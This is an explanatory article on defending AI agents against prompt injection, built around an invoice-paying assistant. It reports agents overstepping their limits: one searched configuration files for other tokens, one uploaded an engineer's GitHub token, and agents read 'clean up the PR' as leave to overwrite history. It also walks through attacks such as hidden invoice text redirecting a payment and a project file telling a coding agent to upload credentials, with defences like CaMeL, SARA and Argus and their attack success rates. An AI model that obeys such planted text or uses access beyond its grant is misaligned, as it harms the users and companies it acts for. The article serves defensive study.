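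Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and its accompanying values. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but not the values, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so the test could not show a benefit for that model. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average. It works for agents in a strict hierarchy, but nobody has yet extended its guarantee to agents that share a memory or message one another freely.

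### Mistakes in the labels

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter labelling every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's doesn't. For example, a program can change a variable unless the bank balance is above a certain figure. CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program changes the variable. If the balance is above that figure, the variable is therefore still labelled "public", although anyone who learns its value learns something about the balance.

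Another leak occurs when CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. The loop that starts each new attempt runs outside the interpreter, so no label records what earlier attempts revealed, and enough attempts could reveal the whole secret. Both leaks are harder to exploit than to demonstrate because an outsider doesn't write CaMeL's programs, but they show that the implementation is weaker than the design.

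Garby and colleagues created a small programming language and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its label tracking is correct. Their agent, RANDORI, tests its program in a simulated environment until it works, then runs it in the real one, so error messages from real data never influence the plan. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to verify properties of a plan before it runs.

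RANDORI's planning model can also endorse an untrusted value, declaring in advance that the program may use it where a policy would normally require a trusted one. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

### False values and labels that block everything

Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planning model had endorsed whatever the file contained, as the user's request required, and the agent paid the attacker. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats they meant to stop. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocks the attack but completes fewer honest tasks.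 With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, the number of honest tasks completed fell from 36 to 30.

The accounts assistant has this problem with every invoice. If the attacker changes 1,240 euros to 12,400, CaMeL correctly labels the amount as coming from the merchant's email, but it would give the genuine amount the same label, so the label doesn't help detect the change.

The company could forbid any payment that depends on email, but a strict version of that rule would block legitimate payments too. In FIDES, a tool's result inherits the labels of the tool's arguments. The assistant looks up the merchant's record using a name from an email, so even the account number from the company's own database is labeled untrusted. A looser rule could accept any account number the database returns. But an attacker who is also a registered supplier could then get the quarantined model to return the attacker's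 company name instead of the merchant's, and receive the merchant's money.

The company can avoid much of this by starting from its own records. The program would go through the open purchase orders, take the supplier and amount from each, and use the quarantined model only to check whether a matching invoice has arrived. A hostile email could then make the assistant pay a real supplier too early, but not pay a stranger or the wrong amount. However, Dana would have to handle any bill without a purchase order herself.

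## Checking each action before it is carried out

CaMeL applies its policies inside a special interpreter, but a company can also check an ordinary agent's tool calls by putting a policy enforcement point between the agent and its tools. This component runs outside the model and allows or blocks each call. The accounts assistant's model can still request any payment, but only requests that pass the check reach the payment service.

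Surapani and colleagues describe what the enforcement point should consider for each call. For the paper merchant's invoice, it would receive:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The accounts assistant, acting for Dana | Certificate and token |
| Delegated scope | `payments:schedule` | Token |
| Operation and target | Schedule a payment, at the payment service | Tool call |
| Arguments | Account number, 1,240 euros, Friday's date | Tool call |
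| Session so far | Payments already scheduled | The enforcement point's own records |
| Origin of the request | Dana's message and the merchant's email | Data-flow labels, if the harness keeps them |

Many harnesses don't keep such labels, so a practical rule often has to work without the origin.

### One payment allowed and one denied

The company could write this rule for the accounts assistant:

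```text
allow schedule_payment(account, amount, date) if:
  1. the caller is the accounts assistant, acting for Dana
  2. the token is current and includes payments:schedule
  3. the account belongs to a supplier in the supplier database
  4. that supplier has an open purchase order that Dana approved
  5. amount <= order total - payments already scheduled for the order
  6. the date is within the next 30 days
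otherwise deny
```

Suppose Dana's order for paper came to 1,240 euros and the company has paid none of it. The table compares the genuine payment with the one requested in the hidden white text.

| Condition | 1,240 euros to the account on file | 1,240 euros to the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Caller | Met | Met |
| 2. Token | Met | Met |
| 3. Account | Met | Not met, because no supplier has this account |
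| 4. Order | Met | Not checked |
| 5. Amount | Met, with 1,240 euros outstanding | Not checked |
| 6. Date | Met | Not checked |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

After allowing the first payment, the enforcement point records it against the order. If the same invoice arrives twice, the second payment fails condition 5. A payment of 12,400 euros would also fail that condition. The enforcement point has to read the supplier database and the purchase orders itself, because a hijacked model could falsely identify an account as the merchant's.

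As with CaMeL's policies, the denial doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a meeting invitation contains instructions for a calendar assistant to email the user's salary details to an outsider. The enforcement point blocks both the salary lookup and the email because the user had delegated only permission to read a calendar.

This rule also blocks payment of every electricity bill, because those bills have no purchase order. The company may want options besides allowing or denying a call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it, or roll back an earlier action. With escalation, the electricity bill could go to Dana.

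### Why the check sits outside the model

The company could instead put the six conditions in the assistant's standing instructions, and the model would usually follow them. But those instructions share a context window with the invoice, so text in the invoice could override them. Surapani and colleagues add that nobody can verify a model's compliance against every possible hostile input, and that a model's choice leaves no record of a policy decision. They still value training models to resist injection, because it means fewer bad requests reach the enforcement point.

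The check also has to be unavoidable. If the assistant could run code and contact the payment service directly, a hijacked model could bypass a check built into `schedule_payment`. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put the check.

| Where the check runs | What it can consider | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls that take another route |
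| In the harness | The task, its earlier steps and its sub-agents | Agents built on other frameworks |
| Around one tool | That tool's arguments | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| At an MCP server or gateway | Token, operation and target | Dana's task and the email |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and connections | The purpose of a payment |
| In the payment service | The account and the operation | Often everyone except the holder of the credential |

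A check near the model can use more context, but one near the service is harder to bypass, so Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks. For the accounts assistant, the harness could check the purchase order, and the payment service could refuse payments to any account that isn't in the supplier database.

The need for speed may limit how much each layer can consider. Tallam's prototype decides in under ten microseconds, but Surapani and colleagues expect a check to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds when it has to reason about the task and where each argument came from. These delays add up over hundreds of calls.

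### Authority filled in and authority widened

The rule for payments works because the company already has purchase orders. Many tasks have no such record, and the agent has to find the details as it goes. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (August 2026) distinguishes details that fill in authority the user has already given from details that would widen it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search returns a file identifier, which tells the agent which file to send. The same result might also contain a request to send a copy to an outside address, which the user did not authorize.

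The paper's system, SARA, uses language models to tell these apart:

1. Before the task starts, SARA turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted effects, operations and recipients.
2. A separate probe reads each tool result without the user's request. It doesn't judge whether the text is hostile, only whether the text alone would prompt a tool call. If so, SARA records the tool and the proposed arguments.
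3. From then on, SARA reviews every call that would change something, along with some calls that only read.
4. A call passes if it fits the contract, if it builds on earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded, and if every argument has an acceptable source. That source can be the user's request, one of those earlier calls or a harmless default.

Another rule prevents an attacker's value from gaining authority by being repeated. Suppose the white text contains an account number, and the assistant saves it in a note and reads it back. The number now appears in the result of a legitimate call, but SARA still links it to the email and rejects it unless Dana's own request supports it. SARA clears these links when the task ends, so they wouldn't protect a payment made next month.

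The researchers tested SARA on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with 8,730 attacks in four standard wordings. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo attack success rate | AgentDyn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 65.0% | 15.79% | 16.07% |
| CaMeL | 40.9% | 25.3% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
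| ClawGuard, which checks calls against rules for the task | 68.8% | 52.2% | 4.54% | 4.29% |
| SARA | 66.7% | 56.0% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attacks on SARA succeeded 0.62% and 0.63% of the time, down from 33.28% and 30.91%. CaMeL was slightly more secure with that model but again completed fewer tasks. CaMeL's AgentDyn scores of 25.3% and 49.4% are much higher than the zero that AgentDyn reported, so the two teams probably configured CaMeL or selected tasks differently.

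The researchers also removed parts of SARA one at a time. Without the probe and its records, the attack success rate rose to 3.37% on AgentDojo and 3.02% on AgentDyn. Without the ability to reject a call over a single argument, it rose to 2.49% and 2.73%. Removing the history of successful calls did not make SARA less secure, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell by about 10 and 13 percentage points. Without that history, SARA had no basis for accepting a file identifier that the user couldn't have known. The full system used about twice as many input tokens as the unprotected agent.

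Both main models are old and small, and nobody tuned the attacks to SARA, so the low rates may not hold against a determined attacker. SARA would also have trouble with invoices, because "please pay 1,240 euros" is both data and a request for action. If the probe records it as a request, Dana's message must support the amount. It didn't mention one, so SARA would probably reject an honest payment. If the probe treats the invoice as plain data and nothing else triggers a review, a false amount goes through unchecked. The paper excludes attacks that rely only on false data, so the company would still need its purchase orders.

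### Limits in the operating system

A coding agent can do almost anything through a single tool that runs commands, so the tool's name is little help in judging an action. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to change a file or open a network connection, however the attacker worded the instruction. The paper's system, Argus, was published in November. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small verified programs inside the kernel, and needs no changes to the agent.

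Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in the folder `~/proj`. Argus captures the request from the developer's own input, and a model lists the files and hosts mentioned in the request and what the agent may do with each. Argus discards any file, host or permission that the developer's words don't support. The agent can now edit the project and download packages from an approved site.

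One of the project's files contains an instruction to upload the developer's cloud credentials. The agent runs a command that reads the credentials and passes them to an upload program. Argus allows the read but marks the process as holding sensitive data, and the mark carries over to the upload program. When that program tries to connect, Argus pauses the connection before any data leaves. The developer never named the destination, and a second model judges that the upload doesn't fit the task. Argus then stops only the upload program, so the agent can continue the test. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

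Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark of 126 attack scenarios and ran each five times per model. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of the five runs.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 98.4% |
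| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 97.6% |

The paper's results for each type of attack suggest that the 38.9% figure is slightly too favourable. It includes 15 attempts to disable Argus, all of which failed, but the 97.3% figure excludes them. Excluding them from the first figure as well raises it to 44.1%.

Argus worked best against attacks that looked different from normal work. With GPT-5.1, it stopped all 15 attacks that tried to run an attacker's command, but 12 of the 15 that used search results to leak data still succeeded, because searches and web requests are part of ordinary tasks. Six scenarios tested Argus's own rules. Even with Argus running, three of the six succeeded against each model except Opus 4.7, against which none did. Six scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but the results give little reason to expect Argus to withstand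 an attacker who has studied it.

In the same test, CaMeL completed 77.0% of the tasks with GPT-5.1 but let through 45.2% of the attacks, far more than on AgentDojo. The test gives the agent a command line instead of separate tools, and some of its attacks are in the user's own request, which CaMeL treats as trusted.

Argus runs only on Linux and follows only one agent's processes on one machine. It also doesn't cover attacks that use only authorised operations. For example, a payment of 12,400 euros opens the same connection to the same service as one of 1,240 euros. Argus therefore suits coding agents better than the accounts assistant.

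### Credentials for a single action

An enforcement point is of little use if an attacker can steal the assistant's token and contact the payment service directly. The company can reduce this risk with a broker, a separate program that holds the secrets and adds them to approved calls. Surapani and colleagues recommend issuing authority only when a specific action needs it. A payment would then take four steps:

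1. The harness passes the model's request to the enforcement point. Neither the model nor the harness has a credential for making payments.
2. The enforcement point applies the company's rule.
3. If the payment passes, the broker proves its own workload identity and obtains a credential for this account, amount and date, which works once and expires within a minute.
4. The broker sends the payment and returns only the confirmation.

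The broker's identity doesn't itself permit payments. If it did, it would be another powerful credential for someone to steal.

This arrangement protects against the theft and reuse of a secret, but not against the misuse of a permitted call.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A hostile email gets the model to reveal every secret it can find | It finds no payment credential |
| An attacker copies the credential from a log after the payment | The payment service rejects it |
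| An attacker steals the credential before the broker uses it | The attacker can make only the payment already approved |
| A hijacked model requests a payment that the rule permits but Dana doesn't want | The broker obtains a valid credential and sends the payment |
| An attacker takes over the broker | The attacker can obtain credentials for other payments, unless their issuer also applies the rule |

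A broker can also help when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Neither could have happened if the agents had no access to the tokens.

### What human approval catches

Dana would have to approve the electricity bill, and companies often rely on a person's approval for whatever their rules can't settle. Most evidence on how well people judge these requests comes from coding agents. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission requests according to that Anthropic post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that people were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

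In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own systems, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative to manual approval. These facts less easily explain why the rate fell during a session. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, has also found that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

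Many users stop approving actions individually. In early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which draws on Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets this as a gradual growth of trust, but adds that some users may only have been changing the default setting, manual approval, to suit their preferences. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening, which works only if they can still undo the harm.

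Approval can also fail because of what the person is shown. If the assistant's model writes "Pay the paper merchant 1,240 euros" above an approve button, Dana can't tell that the account is wrong. The WhatsApp attack exploited a similar weakness in Cursor's confirmation window. Surapani and colleagues want the approval request to show the operation, its arguments, the delegated scope and the sources that influenced it, and to let the person edit or narrow the action. The enforcement point should build this display from the actual tool call and warn Dana that the account differs from the one on file.

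Asking users to approve fewer, more meaningful requests may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. They surely reject some plans over taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that they do read plans.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most approvals with a classifier. It has been the default for new sessions on individual and team plans since August. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain an injection.

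Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. In an earlier test, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier is no substitute for careful human review of critical systems.

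Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also worries more about prompt injection than accidents. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. The attacks were also developed against an older model.

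### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

A series of actions can have a bad outcome even when each one correctly passes every check described so far. Suppose payments above 5,000 euros need a manager's approval. A hijacked assistant could schedule three payments of 4,000 euros to the same supplier, each within the limit. A running total would stop this, but the enforcement point has to keep a record of earlier calls. Tallam points out that most existing policy engines evaluate each request separately. They can't express a rule that normally allows an agent to send material outside the company but forbids it from sending anything once it has read confidential material.

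It is harder to keep track of how much information an agent has disclosed than how much money it has spent. Suppose the company lets staff ask the assistant about spending but keeps each supplier's fees confidential, so the assistant may only give totals for three or more suppliers. Someone asks what the company paid its four cleaning firms last month, and the assistant answers 48,000 euros. They then ask for the total without one of the firms, and it answers 37,500 euros. Both answers follow the rule, but together they reveal that the company paid that firm 10,500 euros.

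48,000 − 37,500 = 10,500 euros

The employee now knows that firm's fee, although both answers followed the rule. Database researchers have studied this kind of attack for decades, and a database can refuse a query that overlaps too much with earlier ones. Surapani and colleagues argue that these methods don't work well for agents, which draw on many changing sources rather than one fixed dataset.

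Argus partly addresses this by linking actions across steps. It marks data that comes from a sensitive source, and the mark stays with the data if an agent reads a credential, puts it in an archive and uploads the archive. But command output also returns to the agent, so the agent and everything it later runs become marked too. The second model must then judge even a connection to an approved site, unless the user named the site. The marks also don't show how much harmless answers reveal when combined.

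### Needs that still lack a mechanism

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorising agents and assessed ten families of mechanisms from the literature against them. Two of the researchers independently rated all 70 combinations and initially disagreed on nine. The table gives the best rating that any family received for each requirement.

| Requirement | Best coverage | What is still missing |
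|---|---|---|
| R1. Every call traces back to a verified chain of principals | Substantial | A chain that continues across organisations |
| R2. Delegation states its operations, limits and purpose | Substantial | A shared way to express a task such as "pay this week's invoices" |
| R3. Authority only narrows as it passes down | Complete within a narrow scope | Proof of narrowing that another organisation's system can check |
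| R4. Limits cover what an agent learns by combining sources | Partial | Any way to limit total use of information to what the task needs |
| R5. Authority ends when the task does | Substantial | Cancellation that reaches sub-agents and pending calls |
| R6. An independent control checks every call | Complete within a narrow scope | A standard that all frameworks follow |
| R7. Records resist tampering and lead back to a person | Substantial | Records that connect across organisations |

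A "Complete" rating does not guarantee full protection. R6 received that rating for sandboxing, which controls a program's access to its computer but can't determine whether Dana wanted a payment. A low rating means only that the researchers found no suitable mechanism in the 89 sources they reviewed.

They also assessed three possible setups: an MCP server with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, and a workflow between two organisations. None met R3 or R4 even partially. In their view, the setups fail R3 because they pass along a credential without describing the task it is for. Meeting R4 would require a new kind of reasoning about whole sequences of actions.

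For a single agent with fixed tools in one company, they consider R1 and R6 essential and R4 less urgent. But a single assistant disclosed the cleaning firm's fee, so a company that lets its staff ask an agent questions may need R4 much sooner.

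## Recording who acted and on whose authority

After the enforcement point blocks the 1,240-euro payment to the attacker's account, the hostile email is still in the supplier folder and the attacker still controls the paper merchant's mailbox. Someone at the company has to find out why the assistant requested the payment. The payment service never received the request, so its log has no record of it.

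### What ordinary logs leave out

If the payment had gone through, its log entry would have looked normal. It would name Dana or the assistant, depending on how the company had set up the assistant's access, or both if the service logs the token's actor field. It wouldn't mention the email that prompted the payment. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of a web page hijacking an agent that is using an employee's token and getting it to export a customer list at 2 a.m. In the company's security logs, this would look like a legitimate export by that employee.

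*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the typical log entry as "payment executed", with no clear link to the user's request, the approvals or the delegation. Much of the missing information exists elsewhere. The mail server logged that the assistant fetched a message, and the authorisation server logged that it issued a token. The harness has the whole conversation, unless it has compacted or deleted it. But often only the timestamps connect these entries, and if four copies of the assistant are running at the end of the month, the timestamps overlap.

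### A record of the denied payment

The enforcement point could write this record when it denies the payment:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-0412",
  "time": "2026-11-30T09:14:22Z",
  "trace_id": "job-7f3a",
  "parent_id": "int-0407",
  "recorded_by": "spiffe://company.example/finance/payment-check",
  "on_behalf_of": "dana@company.example",
  "actor": "spiffe://company.example/finance/accounts-assistant",
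  "instance": "copy-3",
  "model_requested": "model-name-and-version",
  "instructions_hash": "b82d...",
  "token_id": "tok-88f1",
  "scope": ["payments:read", "payments:schedule"],
  "operation": "schedule_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "account": "XX12 3456 7890 4471",
    "amount": "1240.00 EUR",
    "date": "2026-12-04"
  },
  "content_read": [
    {"tool": "read_email", "item": "msg-7731", "hash": "9c1e..."},
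    {"tool": "look_up_supplier", "item": "paper-merchant", "hash": "41b0..."}
  ],
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "supplier-payments rule, condition 3",
  "previous_hash": "e05a..."
}
```

| Field | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| `event_id`, `time` | Which event this is and when it happened |
| `trace_id` | Which other records belong to the same job |
| `parent_id` | Which message from Dana started the job |
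| `recorded_by` | The enforcement point wrote the record, so the agent isn't vouching for itself |
| `on_behalf_of`, `actor`, `instance` | Whose authority the request used, which program made it and which running copy |
| `model_requested`, `instructions_hash` | Which model the harness asked for, and whether anyone had changed the standing instructions |
| `token_id`, `scope` | Which grant of authority the request relied on and what it permitted |
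| `operation`, `arguments` | What the model asked for |
| `content_read` | Which tool results the model had received before it asked |
| `decision`, `reason` | The enforcement point refused because no supplier has this account |
| `previous_hash` | Whether someone has altered or removed an earlier record |

The enforcement point can fill in most of these fields from the request, the token and its own rules, but the harness must supply the model details and `content_read`. Listing what the model has read is much easier than labelling every value, because the harness itself put each tool result into the context window.

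The investigator can now work back from the denial:

1. The reason is condition 3, so the question is where the account number came from.
2. The `parent_id` leads to Dana's request to pay the week's invoices, which contains no account number.
3. The investigator searches the stored text of both tool results. The supplier database returned a different number. The requested one appears in the text that the harness extracted from an attachment to message 7731.
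4. The hash of the stored text matches the record, so this is the text the harness reported giving the model.
5. Opened normally, the attachment looks harmless. In the extracted text, the investigator finds the hidden passage next to the account number.
6. The mail server's log shows that the message came from the merchant's real mailbox. The company phones the merchant, removes the email and searches its other records for jobs that read the same message.

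The third step works only if the company keeps the extracted text as well as the attachment. The company should also check whether the assistant saved the account number in its notes.

The matching number proves where the value appeared, but it doesn't quite prove that the hidden passage caused the model to use it. The investigator could run the saved prompt several times each with and without the passage. If the model requests the attacker's account only when the passage is present, that is strong evidence that the passage was the cause. A false invoice amount would be harder to investigate, because the model is supposed to take amounts from invoices.

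### The auditing architecture proposed at the IETF

Dana's employer can design its own records, but an action that involves several organisations needs records that all of them can read. Kuehlewind, at Ericsson, and Birkholz, at the Fraunhofer SIT research institute, propose four types of record in the architecture they submitted to the IETF on 18 May 2026.

| Type | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
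| Interaction | Requests, replies, approvals and refusals | Dana asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another | The assistant gives the invoice checker `suppliers:read` for half an hour |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | Dana adds `payments:schedule` to `payments:read` |
| Action | A tool call where it takes effect | The payment service schedules a payment |

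The third type matters because an agent's permissions can change during a task. An auditor can replay the transitions in sequence to work out what the assistant was allowed to do at 09:14, even if its permissions had changed by noon.

Each participant records its own part. A service records the request as it arrived, even if the agent reported sending something different. The participants also pass along a shared audit context, in web headers or inside the access token, so that an auditor can later join their records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted, because the auditor is examining its behaviour, and the store of records as only partly trusted. The auditor can check both against the services' own records.

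The draft's sample action record has a `parent_id` that points to the user interaction behind the action. For the injected payment, that would be Dana's request, which correctly records the authority but doesn't point to the email. The planned interaction format could include traces of tool calls, so the email might still be somewhere in the records. A field like `content_read` would link it directly to the payment.

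The field names are placeholders, and the draft lists 11 pieces of work that would have to become specifications. To start on them, Kühlewind (the same person, with the name spelled differently) asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle backed the request, but the IETF declined it on 6 July, before its summer meeting.

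AUDIT got its session at the next meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF (2026) describes as an initial, community-wide discussion of a topic that may be ready for new work. The agenda excluded presentations of solution drafts and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. Such a session can't create a working group by itself, and the outcome of this one is not yet clear. The May version of the draft expired on 19 November.

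Sweeney had already objected to the scope in May, pointing out that a shopper's agent may visit many retail sites that have no OAuth server and recognise it only by a session cookie. The proposed records work well for services that use OAuth, but Sweeney wanted the charter to cover these other sites too. Although Sweeney is building a product that delegates credentials to agents in this situation, the gap is real, because a retailer that never receives a token can't record who delegated what.

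### What a tamper-evident log and a signature prove

An attacker who takes over the company's systems might delete the records that lead back to the email. An employee who made a mistake might have a reason to do so too. The `previous_hash` field makes such changes detectable. If *r* is a record and *H* is a hash function, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₄₁₂ = H(r₄₁₂, h₄₁₁)

Changing record 411 changes its hash, so it no longer matches the value stored in record 412. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the company has to regularly send the latest hash to an outside party that won't change it. Records written since the company last sent a hash remain unprotected.

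Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose using a transparency log, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each record. Such logs usually arrange hashes of the records in a tree, so an auditor can confirm that a log of a million records contains a particular one by checking about 20 hashes. Two auditors can also compare what they received from the log to detect whether their histories differ.

These measures don't ensure that a record is accurate or complete. If the payment service leaves out an event, the log will preserve only the others. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties.

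A signature has a similar limit. It proves that someone used a particular private key on a particular piece of data.

| Valid signature | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's, on the payment request | The harness's key signed this account and amount | Whether Dana wanted the payment, or an email had hijacked the agent |
| Dana's, on an approval | Her key signed the approval | Whether her screen showed the real account number |
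| The enforcement point's, on the denial | Its key signed this record | Whether the harness listed everything the model had read |
| The transparency log's, on a receipt | The log accepted this record | Whether the record was accurate |

Security engineers use "non-repudiation" for several of these, which can mislead. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture, it means that nobody can deny that a record existed with certain contents. The company could therefore hardly deny that its assistant had requested the payment, but Dana could still truthfully say that she never wanted it. Attestation wouldn't settle this either, because a hostile invoice leaves the software unchanged.

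### Who is responsible for an injected action

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, and asks who is responsible when an agent exceeds a trip's budget or buys something its user told it not to buy. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest an agent's action afterwards. Good records make an action easier to contest, but deciding who bears the loss still requires a rule.

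Suppose the company had no check on account numbers and the 1,240 euros went to the attacker. The attacker is to blame but probably can't be held to account. Each of the other parties could blame something another party did.

| Party | A fact that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Dana | She approved the payment despite a clear warning that the account was new |
| Her employer | It let the assistant pay accounts that were not in the supplier database |
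| The model's developer | It promised a resistance to injection that its own tests contradicted |
| A tool's provider | It changed the tool's description after the company had approved it |
| The paper merchant | It left its mailbox poorly protected |

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information given by its website's chatbot, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision suggests that a deployer can't avoid a customer's claim by blaming its agent.

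*Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) is closer to the accounts assistant's case, although people made the payment. A hacker got into a car dealer's email and sent false bank details to a buyer, who used them to pay. A US appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to divide the loss according to how much each side's carelessness had contributed. Under that approach, a court would consider both the company's permissive payment rule and the security of the merchant's mailbox, and the records would be important evidence.

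Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank's record that someone used the customer's payment credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove otherwise. Businesses can agree to give up that protection, so Dana's employer would have to check its contract with the bank. Its contracts with the model developer and the tool provider would matter too, since software suppliers commonly cap what a customer can recover.

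None of these sources deals with an agent that followed a hidden instruction. I think claimants will usually pursue the deployer first, because it chose the tools and the limits on them. Whether the deployer can pass the loss on will depend on the contracts and on what the other parties knew.

### What the records reveal about people

The details that help an investigator can also help someone profile the user. Flanagan imagines people who use agents to manage a medical condition, look for affordable housing, or find new work without their current clients knowing. Trackers and data brokers already draw conclusions about people from the websites they visit. An agent's records could reveal more, including what the person wanted, what constraints they had, and which decisions they were willing to delegate.

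Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company involved needs all these details, but if each receives the same identifier for the agent or the task, they could combine what they know. Identifying a program as an agent doesn't have to identify its user, but the information that makes a service trust the agent might identify the user.

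Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept much of this objection. They point out that a shared trace identifier reveals that a larger job exists and roughly how big it is, and that the delegation chain reveals who took part earlier. People already use similar data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts and scout targets for attack. An employer's own records can be intrusive too, since a log of everything Dana asks the assistant is also a detailed log of Dana's work.

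A service often needs proof of authority but not the name of the person who gave it. A hotel could accept a token stating that its holder may book one room for up to 150 euros, signed by an issuer the hotel trusts. If there were a dispute, the issuer could identify the person. The token must not be reusable elsewhere, because services could link its uses by serial number. To prevent this, the agent could get a new token for each booking, or use cryptography that proves it holds a valid permission without showing the same value twice. Neither method hides the person's identity if they then give the hotel their name and payment card.

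Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to make the records themselves less revealing:

- Each service gets a different identifier for the same agent, so two services can't match their records by comparing identifiers.
- The sender encrypts the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it.
- At the company's boundary, an opaque identifier replaces the list of earlier participants, and only the company keeps the key to it.
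- The public log receives a hash of a conversation, while the conversation stays in protected storage.

Hashing an amount may not hide it. There are only 10 million possible amounts up to 100,000 euros, counted in cents, so a computer could quickly hash them all and see which one matches the hash in a record. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret. Even then, the receipt reveals that something happened at a certain time.

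These measures also make investigations slower. A supplier with only an opaque identifier has to ask Dana's employer which agent and which person were behind a request, and the employer may refuse. For a disputed payment, these drawbacks seem acceptable, because the alternative is telling every supplier who is behind each request.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the text the model read. Deleting it after 30 days would protect Dana and everyone who writes to her. But if the assistant had saved the attacker's account number in its notes and used it two months later, the investigator would have only a hash of the email it came from.
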